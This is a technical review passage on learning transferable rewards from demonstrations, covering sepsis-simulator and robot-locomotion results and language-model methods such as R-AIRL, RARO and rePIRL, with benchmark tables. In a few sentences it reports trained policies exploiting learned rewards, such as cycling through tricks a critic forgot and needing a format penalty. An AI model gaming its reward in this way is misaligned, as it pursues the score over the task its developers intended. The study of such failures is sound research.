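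The cancellation is only "first-order", so it removes the error proportional to the mismatch but can leave smaller terms that depend on the mismatch squared. It also can't correct the equation itself. If having too few source recordings causes the 0.9 to be estimated as 0.89, the solution is about 9.1, and the problem goes unnoticed because there is no mismatch.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and weight on the entropy bonus. They used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, with no treatment as the anchor. The table shows the results for three entropy weights in the target. The value error is the mean squared error over all states, and the regret is the return lost compared with the best policy.

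| Entropy weight | Value error, sequential | Value error, joint | Regret, sequential | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method reduced the value error by a factor of 8 to 12, but the regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, so an error that shifts all those values by the same amount doesn't change any decision. The gain in accuracy is therefore much more useful for predicting how well a treatment policy will do than for finding the policy.

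A variant that starts from the sequential solution and learns a correction had the same regret of 0.168 at the lowest entropy weight, but its mean squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the sequential method and 4.8 for the full joint method. So an agent can do equally well in one target with a much less accurate reward. The joint method is also less convenient than a frozen reward, because each new target requires solving the combined problem again with the original demonstrations.

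### Rewards learned through abstracted states

All these methods use the same state description in every environment. But the states that a good policy visits can differ so much between environments that a reward learned in one is unreliable in another. For example, an ant with two disabled legs holds its remaining legs in positions that an ant with a different injury never reaches, although their torsos move forward in much the same way.

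In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) try to make the reward depend on what several source environments have in common. A single encoder network compresses states from all the source environments into short codes, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original states. Training therefore favours codes that keep shared features, since each decoder can supply the details of its own environment. A discriminator compares the codes of expert and learner states, and its output guides updates to a separate state-only reward network, as in f-IRL. Each source environment has its own learner policy, which is trained on this reward.

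Each reward was learned from two source environments and then used to train a new policy in a third. The half-cheetah had a disabled rear leg in one source, a disabled front leg in the other, and no disabled legs in the target. The ant had a different pair of legs disabled in each environment. In the last test, the sources were two versions of a task in which a robot arm feeds a person, and the target task was to scratch an itch. The table gives scores on the target's true reward. I2L is an earlier imitation method designed for changes in dynamics.

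| Target | AIRL | f-IRL | I2L | Gui and Doshi | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, no disability | 2,684 | 3,582 | 4,513 | 4,746 | 7,590 |
| Ant, new pair of legs disabled | 947 | 1,598 | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Scratching an itch | −22.4 | −21.4 | −10.1 | −3.8 | −1.2 |

Gui and Doshi's reward gave the best score in every target environment, although the half-cheetah reached only 63% of the expert's score. They attribute this shortfall to the reward, which concentrates on the torso and does not encourage the coordinated leg movement that the injured experts could not demonstrate.

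The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the codes. Gui and Doshi say that AIRL and f-IRL rely on a single training environment, so part of the advantage may come from the second source environment. They also report that expert behaviour looks more similar across environments when measured in codes than in raw states. But these distances depend on the scale of the codes, so an encoder can reduce them by producing smaller numbers.

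The finished reward network takes the raw state as input, and only the discriminator uses the codes. The method can therefore help when environments differ in which states the agent visits, but its reward cannot be applied directly to a robot with a different number of joints, because that robot's state has a different length. Transfer to such a robot would require a reward that takes the codes as input and an encoder that can handle the new robot's states.

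## Recovering rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, though some methods treat a whole reasoning step or answer as one action. The dynamics are known, because choosing a token adds it to the text. They become uncertain only when the next piece of text comes from outside, such as a user's reply or a program's output. The demonstrations are prompts with answers from a person or a stronger model.

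The dynamics are known and a token has the same effect in every task, so potential shaping that cancels in one task also cancels in the others. This removes one of the main obstacles to transfer. However, AIRL's theorem about state-only rewards doesn't apply, because it requires all states to be linked. Texts form a tree, in which two texts are linked only if they are identical up to the last token.

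The prompts and the model that answers them change between tasks. Transfer therefore depends mostly on whether the reward network gives sensible scores to text unlike its training data.

### Why a fresh agent is a pretrained model

A language model with random parameters would almost never write a readable sentence. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in 10⁵¹. A reward for good answers could not guide such a policy, so every loop starts from a pretrained model. A fresh agent here is another copy of that model or a different pretrained model. GRACE's policies in BabyAI were similar.

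Another copy of the language model starts out writing the same kinds of answers as the original learner did, and the reward network was trained on those answers in its first rounds. This makes the retraining test easier than it is for a robot that starts with random movements. A different model may make mistakes that the reward network was never trained on.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is often the starting model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

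π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model never writes an answer, the trained model won't either, so an error in that answer's reward does no harm. For answers that are merely rare, the protection depends on β. Suppose a correct answer has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, and a piece of nonsense has a probability of one in a billion but mistakenly gets a reward of 2. All other answers get 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the nonsense 0.004% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 49% of the time.

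The formula also means that a reward fitted to an expert depends on the reference model. In the earlier two-action example, the expert picks action a 90% of the time. If the reference model picks it half the time and β = 1, the fitted reward gap is ln 9. A model that already picks it 90% of the time would move to 98.8% when trained on this reward with the same penalty, while one that picks it 10% of the time would reach only 50%. Training on the same frozen reward can therefore overshoot the expert with one model and fall short with another, even on the same task.

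### Supervised fine-tuning and joint learning

The standard way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning applied to text. It raises the probability of each token in the expert's answer, given the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe joint reward and policy learning as maximising the same likelihood with one extra constraint, that the policy must be the best one for some reward in the sense of the formula above.

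Any policy π satisfies this constraint if the reference model gives some probability to everything π writes, because π is then optimal for the reward r = β log(π/π_ref). So if the reward can be any function, SFT and joint learning have the same ideal solution. Any advantage of joint learning must then come from the limits of the reward network, the finite data, or the model also training on its own answers.

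According to the survey, training a model on its own answers should help it generalise, because a model trained to copy an expert can make mistakes that lead it into text the expert never wrote. But the survey also cites recent work in which SFT's guarantees don't get worse for longer texts. That result holds only if training minimises the loss exactly, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network.

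The survey's algorithm for joint learning alternates between two steps. It trains the reward network to score each demonstration above the model's own answer to the same prompt, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the new reward. Zeng and colleagues started from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that had already had SFT on a set of conversations. Training on the same conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of ten, from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a related method, trains the policy directly on pairs of demonstrations and model answers, without a separate reward network. It scored 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. The comparison didn't include a model given more SFT, so some of the gain may come from additional training.

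### R-AIRL

R-AIRL, the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns to score the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The discriminator is a copy of the language model with a new output layer, which estimates for each token the probability that it belongs to good reasoning. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question, with reasoning.
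2. A program sorts the examples. The good ones are the expert's reasoning and any policy answer whose final result matches the expert's. The bad ones are the remaining policy answers and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning, for example with a plus sign changed to a minus.
3. The discriminator D takes three training steps on examples from the 50 most recent batches.
4. The reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D). The policy takes one step towards answers whose average reward is above the mean of the eight.

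Only the discriminator trains for the first 250 steps, so the policy has a usable reward from its first update. The two then train together for 400 steps.

Sorting by final result keeps the discriminator's output from becoming constant, as GAIL's does, because it must still separate right answers from wrong ones. When questions have one correct answer, this sorting is close to a correctness check, and much of R-AIRL's success depends on it. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K without the sorting and 56% with it.

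The table compares SFT, R-AIRL with a reward read from the final token, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final result. MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, and MedReason has medical ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
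| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings. The gains on GSM8K were large, but the others were at most 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. The correctness reward did better in all nine. Since R-AIRL already compares final results, someone with questions like these could use that comparison directly as the reward. The main reason to learn a reward would then be to reuse it for something else.

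The researchers also tried scoring every fifteenth token and every token. Scoring only the final token worked best in seven settings, and choosing the best option for each setting still gave seven wins over SFT. Scoring every token was unstable, and Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K that way. In some runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. To limit these problems, they kept the version of each model that was most accurate on validation questions, which again requires known answers.

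Averaging the reward over an answer's tokens can make shaping favour longer answers. For example, shaping with a potential of 2 at the prompt and 0 at the end, without discounting, subtracts 2 from the total reward of every answer. After averaging, this reduces the reward by 0.02 per token for an answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.01 for one of 200.

### RARO

Many tasks have no single correct result to compare. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic that sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and has to say which is the expert's. It can also declare a tie. Their method, RARO, uses one language model for both roles. In each round:

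1. The policy reasons about each question and writes several answers.
2. The critic reasons about each pair of answers and gives its verdict. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.
3. The critic judges a second set of pairs, half of them new and half from a store of all past answers. It earns 1 for identifying the expert and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
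4. A single update trains the shared model on both sets of rewards.

A critic that is less than 55% sure therefore does better to declare a tie. If the policy matched the expert perfectly, the critic would always declare a tie and every answer would earn 0.6. The reward would be flat, as in GAIL, but steady, whereas a critic forced to choose would reward answers at random.

Without the store of past answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT.

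The table gives the main results. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

| Task | Parameters | Starting model | SFT | RARO | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
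| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | |

The SFT models trained on answers without reasoning, so part of RARO's lead comes from reasoning before answering. In Countdown, RARO solved 33.1% of problems with 256 tokens for reasoning and 61.3% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. The mathematical tasks also make the critic's task easier. If the policy's result matches the expert's, the critic has little basis for distinguishing them, so a correct answer should usually earn at least the tie reward. Poetry is a better test of learning from demonstrations alone, but the rewards and the policy's performance oscillated during training on it.

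### rePIRL

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, adapt guided cost learning to language models. Their reward network scores every token, and the demonstrations are solutions to mathematics and programming problems by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four for each problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy writes four solutions per problem, and a program checks them. Correct solutions join the demonstrations, and wrong ones serve as the learner's samples.
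2. The reward network raises its average score for the first group and lowers it for the second. Each wrong solution gets the weight from guided cost learning, its exponentiated total reward divided by its probability.
3. The policy trains on the result of the correctness check plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward.

The correctness checks mean that the reward does not come from demonstrations alone.

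Long texts make the weights very uneven. If two solutions of 1,000 tokens have the same total reward but their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.01 per token, one weighs about 22,000 times as much as the other. A single solution can then determine most of the update. Even so, dropping the weights and giving the policy more updates per round worked less well than keeping them.

With Qwen3-4B, rePIRL averaged 41.6% on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4% for the same training with only the correctness check and 25.7% for behavioural cloning. On two programming tests it averaged 39.8%, compared with 35.5% for correctness-only training and 31.5% for behavioural cloning. These scores come from one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 random samples, rePIRL's lead over correctness-only training in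 mathematics shrank from 3.2 points to 1.2.

### Reusing the frozen rewards

All three methods can use the frozen reward to choose among several answers to the same question. For R-AIRL, picking the best of 16 answers beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that had reached only 38.4%. Using rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to rank answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by SFT also raised accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points, even when the reward came from a different set of questions.

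A majority vote among the answers needs no reward, and it often did better than the learned rewards when there were many samples. For the same Qwen2.5-7B model on GSM8K, voting among 16 answers added 15.6 points, while the learned rewards added 8.3 to 11.3. With two answers, voting added 0.3 points and the rewards added 5.4 to 6.4. In rePIRL, by contrast, the frozen reward consistently beat voting on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

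RARO's critic can compare the policy's answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. In poetry, the only task without a correct answer, the same model's win rate stayed at 25.0%.

Ranking answers with a recovered reward is a much weaker test of that reward than training on it. Choosing the best of 16 answers makes any one answer at most 16 times as likely, so a wrongly rewarded answer that the model writes once in a million attempts stays rare, whereas reinforcement learning can make it the model's usual answer.

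Of the three methods, only rePIRL was given something close to a retraining test. Wu and colleagues froze the reward network and used it to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, without correctness checks. They describe the result as comparable to training with such checks but give no exact scores in the text. They also added a penalty for badly formatted answers to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. The new policy started from the same base model as the original learner, so the test did not cover transfer to a different model.

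Neither the R-AIRL researchers nor Cai and colleagues trained a new policy on their frozen rewards. Such a test would be hard to set up for RARO on new questions because its critic compares answers, and without an expert's answer it could only compare the new policy's answers with one another. Cai and colleagues add that the critic can prefer very different answers at different points in training, so the frozen reward depends on when training stops. Whether a different language model could learn from the frozen reward remains untested for all three methods.

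IRL++ restarts the policy during reward learning. None of the three methods does, although a restart only requires reloading the starting model. A restarted policy would again make that model's typical mistakes, and the reward network could train on them with its current parameters. In R-AIRL, a restart halfway through joint training would discard 200 policy updates.
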